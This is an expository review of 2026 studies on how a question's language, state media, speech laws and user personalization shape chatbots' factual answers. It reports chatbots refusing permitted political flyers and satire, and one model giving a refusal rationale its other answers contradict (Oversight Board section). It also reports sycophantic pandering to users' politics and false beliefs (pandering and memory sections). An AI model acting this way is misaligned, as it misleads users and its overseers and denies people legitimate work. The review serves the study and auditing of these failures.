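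Most of the statements are judgements, such as whether Russia was justified in using force, so these scores do not measure how often answers were false. Other tests come closer to doing so. Euronews (2026) reports that Policy Genome, a research project, found that the language of a question affected how likely answers about the war were to contain disinformation or propaganda. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined older chatbots' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Google's Bard in Russian and Microsoft's Bing Chat in Ukrainian each gave accurate answers about 30% of the time or less. Bard was much more accurate in Ukrainian, so the language with the least accurate answers depended on the chatbot.

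The language of a question can also determine whether the answer is up to date. In 2026, ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in English and Persian. In Persian, several chatbots did not mention the current war in Iran and treated it as hypothetical or gave outdated information, even though Persian speakers were among the people with most reason to ask about it.

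### The country an answer is about

The subject of a question can matter too. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries during 2025. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 5. Average scores for factual accuracy ranged from about 3.75 to 4.38, with Brazil and Egypt highest and Mexico, Romania and Colombia among the lowest. Scores for balance, which covers whether an answer includes the relevant sides, ranged from 3.38 in Peru to 4.12 in Brazil.

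The weaker answers usually omitted facts rather than getting them wrong. On Romanian healthcare, the chatbots correctly described low spending and staff shortages, but mostly left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate the debate in Romania. Dragomir and colleagues think chatbots do better on subjects that are well documented internationally. Egypt's high score fits this, because foreign organisations have recorded its persecution of gay people in detail.

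The researchers asked questions in English and in local languages but did not publish separate scores for each, so the results cannot show how language affects the answers. Different experts also judged different topics in each country, so a gap of half a point could partly reflect stricter marking.

### How well do the repairs work?

The easiest fix is to add an English name in brackets, which users can do themselves. This helps most with models trained mainly on English and does little for large multilingual models that already recognise the name. It cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

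Developers can also train a model on the same facts in many languages. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages for this purpose. They used it to compare four training methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and the more multilingual Qwen. The table shows the changes for Qwen, in percentage points. For "open answers", the model answered questions about a separate set of facts without a list of options.

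| What the training encourages | Right in all 12 languages | Open answers, trained languages | Open answers, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| The correct option in each language separately | +3.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| The same preferences among options in every language | +6.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Answers that match the model's English ones | +1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
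| Correct answers, with a bonus if all 12 are right | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Training on matching preferences produced the largest gain in consistency, but the gain disappeared when Qwen wrote its own answers. On OLMo, this method also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every language from 1.5% to 4.1%. An audit that measured only agreement would have counted this increase as progress. The method with the bonus did best on Qwen's open answers, including in ten languages not used in training.

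A method that works for one model can fail on another. Matching English worked best for OLMo, where it improved open answers by 11.8 points in trained languages and 8.9 in new ones, but it lowered Qwen's score on a test of broader knowledge by 2 to 3 points. Having the models read translated talks before any of this training made Qwen's open answers worse by 9 to 12 points.

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it answers. Manev found cases where Gemma 3 12B preferred one answer in English and a different one in another language, such as Bulgarian. He compared the activations for the two answers to calculate a direction from the English answer to the other one, then added that direction to the activations when the model answered in English. This brought the English answers closer to the other language's pattern in eight of nine comparisons.

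The target was the model's usual answer in Bulgarian, which need not be more accurate. Steering also worsened answers that had needed no correction. In one configuration, it made answers worse for 182 subjects and better for only 36. Instructing the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the target culture worked about as well and did little damage. But it also raised the share of typically German, Spanish or Bulgarian choices in everyday scenarios from 33% to 86%. An assistant that used this instruction to correct a date might also change its advice on other matters.

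*Fair Fact-Checking* introduces RoSh, a method that moves a model's activations in one language to where the matching English ones would be. In a simplified example, the model represents each claim as two numbers and labels it true if the first is high. In English, true claims are at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates these, but the model uses only the first, which is 4 or 6 in both groups.

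RoSh corrects this with one formula:

new position = (Arabic position − Arabic average) × rotation + English average

The Arabic average is (5, 5) and the English average is (0, 0). Subtracting the Arabic average from (4, 7) gives (−1, 2), and a quarter turn clockwise moves that to (2, 1), the position of a true English claim. In a real model, the researchers calculate the rotation from 750 claims in both languages and apply it at up to three layers. This changes neither the model nor its answers in English.

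On average, RoSh closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, but DeepSeek-67B's rose only from 0.642 to 0.658. When the researchers deliberately matched claims with the wrong translations, scores fell well below their starting point, so the gain depends on pairing claims that mean the same thing. RoSh also raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a separate set of factual questions. RoSh needs translated claims for every language and access to the model's activations. Outsiders have that access for models that companies publish for download, such as Llama and Qwen, but not for closed models such as Claude. The main tests used one-word verdicts, so they show little about long explanations.

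None of these repairs changes the search results an assistant finds, which caused most of the errors about recent news. The repairs also work best for facts with one agreed answer. If death tolls differ between texts in two languages, better recall may only make the model repeat each language's figure more reliably.

### Should every question go through English?

An assistant could translate every question into English, answer in English and translate the answer back. Amina, Boris and Clara would then get the same facts about the shooting, apart from translation errors. This could help most with small models, since all eight models in *Fair Fact-Checking* judged claims better in English than in the other languages on average. But the paper warns that systems that translate claims first have their own disparities. A mistranslated name could make the assistant answer about the wrong person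 or town.

The sailors example shows what such a system could do to local news. One of the BBC Hindi questions was about when and where on VIP Road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed. A Hindi report is the natural place to look, whether the person asking speaks Hindi or English. The assistant should therefore choose where to search based on the subject of the question. If it chooses by the user's language, Hindi and English speakers may read different reports of the same crash, and if it always searches in English, both may miss the best report.

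English sources could help Amina with the shooting if most pages in her language repeat the official toll of 40. But the hospital and burial records behind the figure of 300 are probably in her language. If a local journalist later found that the researchers had counted some victims twice, the correction might appear only in that language. An assistant that searched only in English would then give all three users the same outdated number.

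A better system would search in both languages for all three users and compare how each source arrived at its number. Counting sources would not be enough, because twenty newspapers that reprint a ministry's figure add no evidence to it. Searching twice takes longer and costs more. Some sources will also be in a language the user cannot read. Clara could not check a burial record, so the assistant would need to translate the relevant lines and link to the original.

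Using several languages can also help when a model answers from memory. The voting method in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* draws on what a model has learned in each language without treating English as the standard, but the model has to answer each question several times.

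## Do state media and speech laws shape answers abroad?

Amina's government can tell newspapers at home what to print, but it has no authority over an American AI company or over Clara on another continent. Its account of the shooting could still reach Clara if her assistant's model was trained on those newspapers. Its speech laws could also affect her if the model has learned to refuse requests to criticise that government. Two large studies from 2026 tested widely used models for these effects, one measuring slant and the other mainly refusals to write criticism.

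### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) reports six linked studies. The researchers began with China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some articles and directs newspapers to print them. They used 530,694 scripted articles and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political ideas. They searched for copies in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

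Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. Of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, about 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. That is about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site. Other sites also copy Wikipedia, though, and the ratio fell to 12 when the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way.

State text was more common in documents about politics. Depending on the keyword, about 3% to 24% of documents that mentioned a particular leader or institution matched state text. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

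Companies rarely disclose what they train commercial models on, so the researchers gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of 20-word phrases that were distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were probably in the training data, although this doesn't show that they affected the models' answers.

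To test for an effect, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, a downloadable model from Meta whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave the more pro-government answer in almost 80% of comparisons with the original model, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the model's answers more pro-government, but to a lesser degree.

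Extra training on news articles changed the model's answer to "Is China an autocracy?" The original model answered yes, as did the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. The copy trained on the same number of unscripted news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news also answered no, but described China as a democratic country. The extra training had the most effect on answers in Chinese and in languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese, but it also affected answers in English.

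One of Nature's referees objected that the model in this experiment was fairly small and trained on almost nothing but propaganda, while commercial models learn from a huge mixture including neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. They add that the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most, and in this case that was the state news. The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model more than other Chinese text does, but it doesn't show how far such news has shifted ChatGPT or Claude.

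### The same question in Chinese and in English

If state media affect commercial models, questions about China should get more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. The researchers put 70 such questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the one that reflected better on China's government, leaders or institutions. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

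These percentages show how often one answer seemed more favourable, but not by how much. Suppose that raters always notice a real difference, that every real difference favours the Chinese question, and that raters guess when there is none. If d is the share of pairs that really differ, then:

share choosing the Chinese-prompted answer = d + (1 − d) / 2

A result of 75.3% then means about half of the pairs differed. Each differing pair counts equally, whether one answer uses a slightly warmer adjective or leaves out a massacre.

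The researchers extended the test to more models, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. The judges rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

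Waight and colleagues tested models on questions from real users: 822 Chinese-language ChatGPT prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. In a broader sample of Chinese users' political prompts, 30% asked for information or opinions, while half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay. Some of the slant may therefore reach people who never used ChatGPT but read what it wrote for someone else.

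### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last of the six studies covers 37 countries, from Norway to Turkmenistan, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, on the country's leaders, institutions and politics. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the English answers. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical of the government in the local language.

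This result is a correlation and could have other causes. English-language writers may be unusually hostile to authoritarian governments. The researchers checked this by comparing each language with Spanish and then with Chinese instead of English, and the pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese. Models may also write vague, polite answers in languages they handle poorly, and people in some of the least free countries speak such languages. If that explained the result, answers in those languages should also be more favourable about other countries, but the researchers did not find the same trend when they asked about the United States and China.

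Two other explanations are harder to rule out. People in a country with a controlled press may write warmly about their government because they mean it or are afraid not to. A model might also infer where the user lives from the language and adjust its answer to please them. The Llama experiment offers some evidence that the first explanation is not enough on its own, because scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese text. It offers little evidence about the second.

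Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is conclusive alone, but argue that state media control best explains them all together. That seems right for China, where they found the state media text, showed that models had memorised some of it and demonstrated how training on it can affect a model. For the other countries, they show only that answers differ between languages. They also think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, so the findings are not evidence that Beijing set out to manipulate American models.

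The researchers expect the influence to be strongest when a state publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. Boris is therefore less likely to get only the official toll if newspapers in his own country investigated the shooting, because a model could also draw on their reports in the shared language.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

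The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on models that were current when the paper appeared. Waight and Yang report that the findings held. *Cross-National Audit*, the repeat of the 37-country study, covers newer models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Local-language answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89), and every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

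The new test handles refusals differently from the original study, which sent them to the judge like any other answer. The new test drops a question if the model refused it in either language. That removed 2.5% of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's result therefore covers only the questions it answered in both languages, which may be the less sensitive ones.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models complete more of the state-media phrases than older ones. Part of this increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to four times as much. The scoring uses the best match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary web phrases is more reliable, because each model completed both under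 the same conditions.

Comparing a model's answers in different languages also gives an incomplete measure of its slant. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in both Chinese and English. An auditor who compared only DeepSeek's Chinese and English answers could miss most of that slant.

A company could remove the difference between languages by secretly translating every question into English, or by extensive further training, but the researchers also argue that this would only remove a visible symptom. If state media had also affected what the model says in English, Amina and Clara would both get the slant, and comparing their answers would no longer reveal it.

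### Refusing to criticise governments abroad

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looks at speech laws rather than state media. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by money Meta placed in a trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, and it says Meta had no role in the research.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it made seven requests about each of four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. The ten models tested received 14,000 requests in total and gave 13,524 usable responses. The researchers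 wrote all the requests in English and sent them from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

Two of the requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
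|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the text of the Board's report. A table in the report contradicts the text by showing Gemini 3 Flash refusing some requests about permissive places. Six of the table's rows seem to be mislabeled, because rearranging the labels reproduces the rates in the text.

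Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company, but one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. The two models probably learned from similar text, and if so, training data alone cannot explain that gap. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, but it suggests that training text may explain some of the weaker differences and that developers' later training probably explains the more consistent ones.

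Models' refusals do not always follow local speech law. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet the models refused 23.5% of requests about it on average, compared with about 11% for the other four permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other four. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer against President Erdogan. Perhaps the models avoid subjects that their training marked as sensitive, and speech laws are only one reason a subject is marked that way.

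Some refusals came with explanations that the model's other answers contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Erdogan, saying it makes no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the first reply would think a general rule applied. The Board warns that models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, and wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction affects an answer.

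The Board describes these refusals as extending restrictive laws to people in free countries, but its flyer request makes this harder to judge. The request began "There is a protest in" the country concerned and did not give the user's location. A model could reasonably infer that the user was in Bangkok and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. Most models did refuse flyers more often than limericks. Even if the user were there, a warning about the legal risk would respect their choice more than a refusal does. A fairer test of the Board's claim would use a protest in a free country, for example in Brisbane.

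The restrictive laws made no difference to how often the models refused requests about opinions. For both groups of places, the models declined 41% of questions such as whether a leader had done a good job, and more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence.

When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The Board's scoring counts the second answer as favourable to the government, but some models seem to have judged whether protesting was safe rather than whether it was justified. Among the replies that saw no good reasons to protest, 57% of those about restrictive places mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of those about permissive places.

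### What this means for factual answers

A model that refuses to write a flyer may still answer a factual question. In Pan and Xu's tests, GPT-4o refused none of the questions about Chinese politics, even in Chinese. Clara's assistant might therefore refuse to write a flyer about the shooting but still give her an accurate death toll. The Board did not ask for such facts, so its 34% is not an estimate of how often people abroad are denied them.

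Waight and colleagues asked their judges only which answer was more positive, so their results don't show whether either answer was false. They could check each existing pair of answers against a list of established facts and count the errors and omissions in the Chinese or local-language version.

Their supplementary study of vaccine schedules does compare answers with official records, covering 1,128 recommended doses in 59 countries. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should receive each dose. Opus gave the American age 64.8% of the time, GPT-4o 68.8% and GPT-4 77.8%. Many countries recommend the same age as the United States, but where the official age differed, the models still gave the American one in 51% to 69% of cases.

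Models were somewhat more likely to give the local age if nearly all speakers of the language lived in that country. GPT-4o matched a country's schedule about 8% of the time when the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and about 17% of the time when it had 98%. These estimates cover only doses for which the country's schedule differs from that of the United States. Waight and colleagues see this as a sign that health ministries, like state media, can influence models through the text they publish.

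A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the questions never named a country, so a model had to infer it from the language. Croatian points fairly clearly to Croatia, while German could come from Germany, Austria or Switzerland. A model that infers the country correctly and gives that country's schedule is localizing well, because the right age for a dose varies by country. The American default is more worrying. Parents in dozens of countries could get the same answer, and for many of them it would not match what their own doctor recommends.

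### False claims in English and Mandarin

Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, they asked the chatbots in Mandarin and English about ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. One version of each question was neutral and another assumed that the claim was true. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% in English.

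The difference between English and Mandarin varied a lot by product. Meta's chatbot repeated false claims 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin, and DeepSeek did so 30% and 50% of the time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Each percentage is based on only 20 answers, so Meta's increase is from two answers to five. The overall difference is more reliable, but it still depends on ten claims, and one or two unusual ones could change it noticeably.

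How often chatbots repeated claims depended on the subject as well as the language. They repeated claims about Taiwan in 38% of Mandarin answers and 33% of English ones, compared with 25% and 15% for claims about the West. Asking in English therefore helped less with claims about Taiwan than with those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media to supply much of what a chatbot finds.

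When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of one. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. The chatbot had found this false claim through search, so fixing it requires a different remedy from fixing slant learned in training. A company can block an unreliable site from its search tool within a day, but removing what a model has already learned is harder.

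All ten claims favoured China, so the higher Mandarin figure could partly reflect chatbots checking facts less well in Mandarin, whatever the subject. Lin and Blachez also found stock phrases from Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones. That gap is harder to explain by poor fact-checking alone.

### Do models favour the country that made them?

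Several tests suggest that state influence on a model's answers depends on the country the model came from, as well as on the language of its training text. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and found that both the model and the language of the question affected the slant of the answers.

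But a model's ratings do not always favour its home country or match its owner's views. *Do language models favor their home countries?* asked DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and a small version of GPT-4o to rate six world leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese. Yet it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings among the countries and organisations in the test. Mistral, which is French, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Ukraine's President Zelensky very favourably, although Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, publicly criticised him.

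The same study provides rare evidence of a link between slant and false statements. It tested whether models agreed with invented stories that flattered or attacked each leader. GPT and DeepSeek agreed more readily with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated highly. The link was weaker for attacks. GPT seldom accepted them about any leader, and DeepSeek blocked those on both Xi and Macron. The paper suggests that safety training does more to stop models from insulting people than from praising them falsely. If so, a test that used only hostile rumours would miss much of the problem.

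The study describes this link as causal in one place and as a correlation in another. The weaker description is safer, because something else, such as a large amount of admiring text in the training data, might lead a model both to rate a leader highly and to accept flattering stories about that leader as true. Even a correlation would be useful to auditors, who cannot test a model on a false story before someone invents it but can measure in advance which leaders the model rates highly.

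Home bias also appears in models' ratings of press freedom. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of countries around the world with a human benchmark. The models generally rated countries lower than the benchmark, but five of the six rated their own country more favorably than this tendency would predict, by 7% to 260%. Users could therefore get a distorted view of how free their own press is and find it harder to judge whether to trust the news an assistant cites.

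A model's country of origin matters abroad because developers in other countries build products on the model. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese state's guidance from them. Someone could use an app with a local name and a local owner without knowing that its underlying model came from a country with strict rules about what it may say.

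## Does personalization change the facts a user receives?

Two neighbours can use the same app in the same language and get different answers because the assistant has different information about them. Suppose Amina has told her assistant that she admires her government, while Dana has told hers that she distrusts it. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant may adjust the tone of an answer about the shooting to suit each of them, but not the death toll. In tests, however, information about the user sometimes changes factual answers, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the topic and how hard the researchers tried to cause a failure.

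### Four ways an assistant adapts to its user

The simplest method of personalization is a settings page where users write instructions that the app adds to every conversation. If Amina writes "keep it short and don't run down my country", the assistant may leave out the independent count, although she never asked it to hide anything.

An app with stored memory extracts short notes from past conversations, such as "Amina is a vegetarian". When Amina asks a new question, the app adds either the notes that seem related or all of them to the model's input. A note such as "Amina believes 40 people died" is useful if she asks what she said last week. But if she asks how many people died, the model may treat the number in the note as evidence.

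A developer can also train a small set of extra parameters on one person's writing or ratings. If Amina always gave a thumbs-up to answers with the official toll, her version of the model could become more likely to give that figure, and she would have no note to read or delete. Such training is less common in commercial products. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding text to the prompt is cheaper and easier to offer to many users.

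Finally, a model can respond to traits that the user never states. If Amina calls the protesters "rioters", her choice of word is a clue to her politics, and the model may reply with a similar slant. This can happen in a first conversation with memory switched off.

All four methods can lead to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is flattering or approving of the user, from perspective sycophancy, which is adopting the user's viewpoint when explaining something. An assistant can do either without saying anything false, so a high sycophancy score doesn't show that a user received wrong facts.

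### Chatbots in debate with simulated partisans

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and Grok respond to a user's politics when the user never names them. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, simulated five kinds of American user, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona had confrontational, curious and sympathetic versions. In January and February 2026, the researchers ran each of the 15 versions 100 times with each chatbot. In every run, the simulated user discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety and tried to persuade the chatbot.

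The simulated user ended each discussion with one codeword if it had persuaded the chatbot and another if persuasion seemed hopeless. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. These figures don't measure how often the chatbots accepted falsehoods, because the liberal personas argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, which is true, and the populist persona argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, which many doctors would accept.

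The codewords also partly reflect the persona's manner. Depending on their politics, confrontational personas declared agreement in 50% to 89% of conversations and sympathetic personas in 68% to 98%. A confrontational persona may be slower to accept that the assistant has agreed with it.

The follow-up questions are better evidence about facts. After the debates, in the same session, the researchers asked the chatbots the same six questions. Three called for a number from 0 to 100, such as how confident we can be that the 2020 elections were secure. Both chatbots gave different numbers to users with different politics, and they expressed less confidence in the elections to conservatives. The differences were small on some topics. For example, Grok's average confidence that vaccines don't cause autism stayed above 95 for every persona.

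The other three questions allowed free-form answers. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT explicitly said no to liberal and centrist users more than 85% of the time, but to the most conservative users only about 60% to 70% of the time. Grok's rate fell from about 75% to 65%. Many of the softer answers mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" but were still accurate, because they then said investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT almost always said no when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, whatever the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt most when a question allows a hedged answer.

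The chatbots also sent users to different sources. Grok gave the two conservative personas 95% of its recommendations for outlets that the ratings site AllSides places on the right, and gave liberal personas 81% of its recommendations for outlets on the left. A user who follows such advice may end up with different facts even if the chatbot tells everyone the same thing. Restaurant tips followed stereotypes too. ChatGPT gave the progressive persona 39% of its suggestions for health-food restaurants, compared with the 20% expected from an even split.

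Simulated users express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit. They also examined 7,674 political conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to 1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's score was 0.32 points higher on average. Chatbots therefore echo real users' political vocabulary, but people also echo each other's, and this result doesn't show that the facts changed.

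These findings are compatible with Burn-Murdoch's evidence that chatbots moderate opinions. If two users are at 8 and −8 on an opinion scale and the chatbot answers them at 2 and −2, it moderates both but still gives them different answers.

### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

Memory can carry a user's mistake from one conversation into the next. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed notes recording a user's false belief before neutral factual questions. A note might say, for example, that the user learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without the notes and 40.2% with them. The share of answers that matched the false belief was already 24.3% without them and rose to 52.3% with them.

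Stronger models with more realistic memories did much better on science. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, passed them through three commercial memory systems, and then asked about the same subject. They defined sycophancy as:

P(the answer matches the misconception | the model was right without any history)

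GPT-5.2 could answer roughly 350 of the science and medicine questions on its own. It repeated the user's mistake on 1.1% of these when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and on 2.6% to 3.7% with the memory systems, or about 13 questions with the worst one. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

Sycophancy increased much more on moral questions. On dilemmas with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rose from 5.7% with the full conversation to between 18.1% and 41.2% with the memory systems. This shows that a few stored sentences can strongly influence a capable model, although these sycophantic answers are not factual errors.

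The main cause seems to be that the memory systems tend to store what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the system that produced the most sycophancy, the sycophancy rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. But when memory held a user's correct beliefs, the models fixed 38% to 43% of the science answers they had originally got wrong, so an assistant that ignored everything its users told it would lose some accuracy.

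In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models. They used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure describes unusually difficult cases. They also asked each question three times and counted it as a failure if even one reply deferred too much to the user's beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%, which means that between about 20% and 59% of its individual replies failed. A reply could fail without saying anything false.

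To study ordinary use, Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They asked models for personal advice with and without context from these conversations. Adding a memory profile raised agreement sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1.

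The evidence on long conversations is more mixed. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more sycophantic when given a student's full conversation, but also 15% more sycophantic when given an artificial conversation unrelated to the student. Some of the increase may therefore come from length alone. In debates run by Bisbee and colleagues, each extra turn raised the similarity between the chatbot's text and the user's by only 0.0016, on a scale where 1 means identical.

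A model also has to work out what the user thinks before it can adopt that view. Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate, on a four-point scale, how well political explanations reflected their own perspective. Ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when the model had accurately inferred the student's politics. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred politics accurately for 71% of the students and Claude for 45%.

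Knowing that an assistant flatters doesn't fully protect a user. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses this with an economic model of an AI that values both accuracy and how the user feels. An informed user can discount the predictable flattery but still learns less, because the advice depends less on the truth. For example, if Amina's assistant would say 40 whether the evidence pointed to 40 or to 300, she couldn't tell which figure the evidence supported, even if she knew the assistant did this. A user who is unaware of the flattery does worse and mistakes it for information.

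### When a user's history crowds out a fact

Most memory tests measure either whether a model can recall personal details or whether it gets facts right. Sun and colleagues built PFQABench to test both. It has 1,000 questions for 500 artificial users with long chat histories. Half can only be answered from the history, and half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. The researchers chose factual questions that were similar to topics in each user's history but couldn't be answered from it.

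Their remedy, called Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering, adjusts a model's activations while it answers. It treats the effect of the history as a shift:

v = (activations with the history) − (activations without it)

The researchers first find the layer where the history most affects how likely the model is to give the correct answer. At that layer, a simple classifier estimates p, the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer. The best version of the method then applies one of two corrections:

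if p ≥ t: new activations = activations with the history − v

if p < t: new activations = activations with the history + g(p − 0.5)s

Here t is a threshold, g sets the strength of the correction, and s is a direction from typical personal answers towards typical factual ones. For Llama, the researchers set t to 0.5 and g to 3. If p is 0.8, subtracting v restores the activations the model would have at that layer without any history. If p is 0.3, the multiplier is 3 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.6, which pushes the model away from s and towards the history. With these settings, the method either removes the history's influence or increases it.

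| Model and type of personalization | Factual questions correct | Personal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, retrieved chats | 8.8% → 80.4% | 35.6% → 34.8% |
| Qwen 7B, retrieved chats | 40.4% → 79.2% | 35.6% → 33.6% |
| Qwen 14B, retrieved chats | 30.0% → 80.0% | 38.8% → 36.0% |
| Qwen 14B, running summary of the user | 25.6% → 58.0% | 23.6% → 22.8% |

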